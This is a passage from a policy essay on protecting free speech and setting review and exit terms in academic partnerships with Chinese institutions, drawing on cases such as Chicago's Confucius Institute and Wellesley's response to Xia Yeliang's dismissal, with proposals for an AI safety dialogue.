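Promises of free speech have held better inside the classroom than outside it. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed 12 American universities that ran degree programs in China with Chinese partners. Six had protections for academic freedom in writing. Teachers and students generally said they could discuss what they liked in class, though some described censoring themselves. Fewer than half of the programs had uncensored internet access. The interviews may make the programs look freer than they were, because people who censor themselves have reason to be careful with investigators too.

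In a dialogue, the promise needs to cover what participants say outside the meetings. Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators ask people to set aside wider political disagreements so they can work on AI risks. That is sensible during a discussion of model testing, but a participant should be able to publish an article about Xinjiang the following week and still be invited back.

Since August 2025, a law in England has required universities to take reasonable steps to protect free speech. *United Kingdom*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports that the regulator's advice may rule out some existing arrangements with China, including terms attached to Chinese state scholarships. New conditions of registration will add to universities' duties from April 2027, according to Mondaq's *OfS Consultation On New Free Speech Conditions Of Registration*. An English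 university that agreed to keep a Chinese partner's critics off a program could therefore face legal trouble.

Fixed review dates have the best record. The University of Chicago's five-year agreement for a Confucius Institute was due for renewal in September 2014, and more than 100 of the university's professors had petitioned against the institute. A Chinese newspaper article then portrayed the head of the agency behind the institutes as having brought the university into line with a stern letter and a phone call. The university called the published comments incompatible with an equal partnership, stopped negotiating, and let the agreement run out. Because the agreement was ending anyway, the university could leave simply by not renewing it.

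A review can also preserve a partnership by narrowing it. The United States and China had renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation roughly every five years since 1979. After several short extensions and a lapse, they renewed it in December 2024 but left out AI and semiconductors, as the Royal Society notes. Safety researchers may regret this, since an agreement that excludes AI doesn't help a joint project on testing models.

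A review every few years is too slow if the partner's conduct changes suddenly. Under the United Nations principles, companies should reassess a relationship at regular intervals, before major decisions, and when conditions around it change. The agreement should therefore state which changes would trigger an early review.

Written grounds for ending an engagement work only if people are willing to use them. In 2024, England's university regulator provided one such ground in draft guidance that told universities to end overseas agreements that restrict free speech (Times Higher Education's *Close overseas partnerships that harm free speech, says OfS* (2024)). Governments often leave without any agreed ground. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and several military matters. During the dispute over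 a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way. Two research institutes can't prevent that, but they can promise not to cancel their own workshop over an unrelated dispute.

In 2013, soon after Wellesley College in Massachusetts formed a partnership with Peking University, the Chinese university was considering whether to dismiss Xia Yeliang, an economist who had called for political reform. More than 130 Wellesley professors signed an open letter saying they would ask their college to reconsider the partnership if he lost his job because of his views. That condition was tested in October, when Peking University dismissed him. The university said the reason was poor teaching, while Xia said it was politics.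 The Wellesley faculty voted to keep the partnership, and the college invited Xia as a visiting scholar, which helped him more than ending the partnership would have.

The letter specified a clear trigger but no way to establish whether Peking University had met it. The London institute could avoid this problem if its agreement named someone outside both institutions to decide such a question within 60 days and made refusal to give that person the records a ground for leaving.
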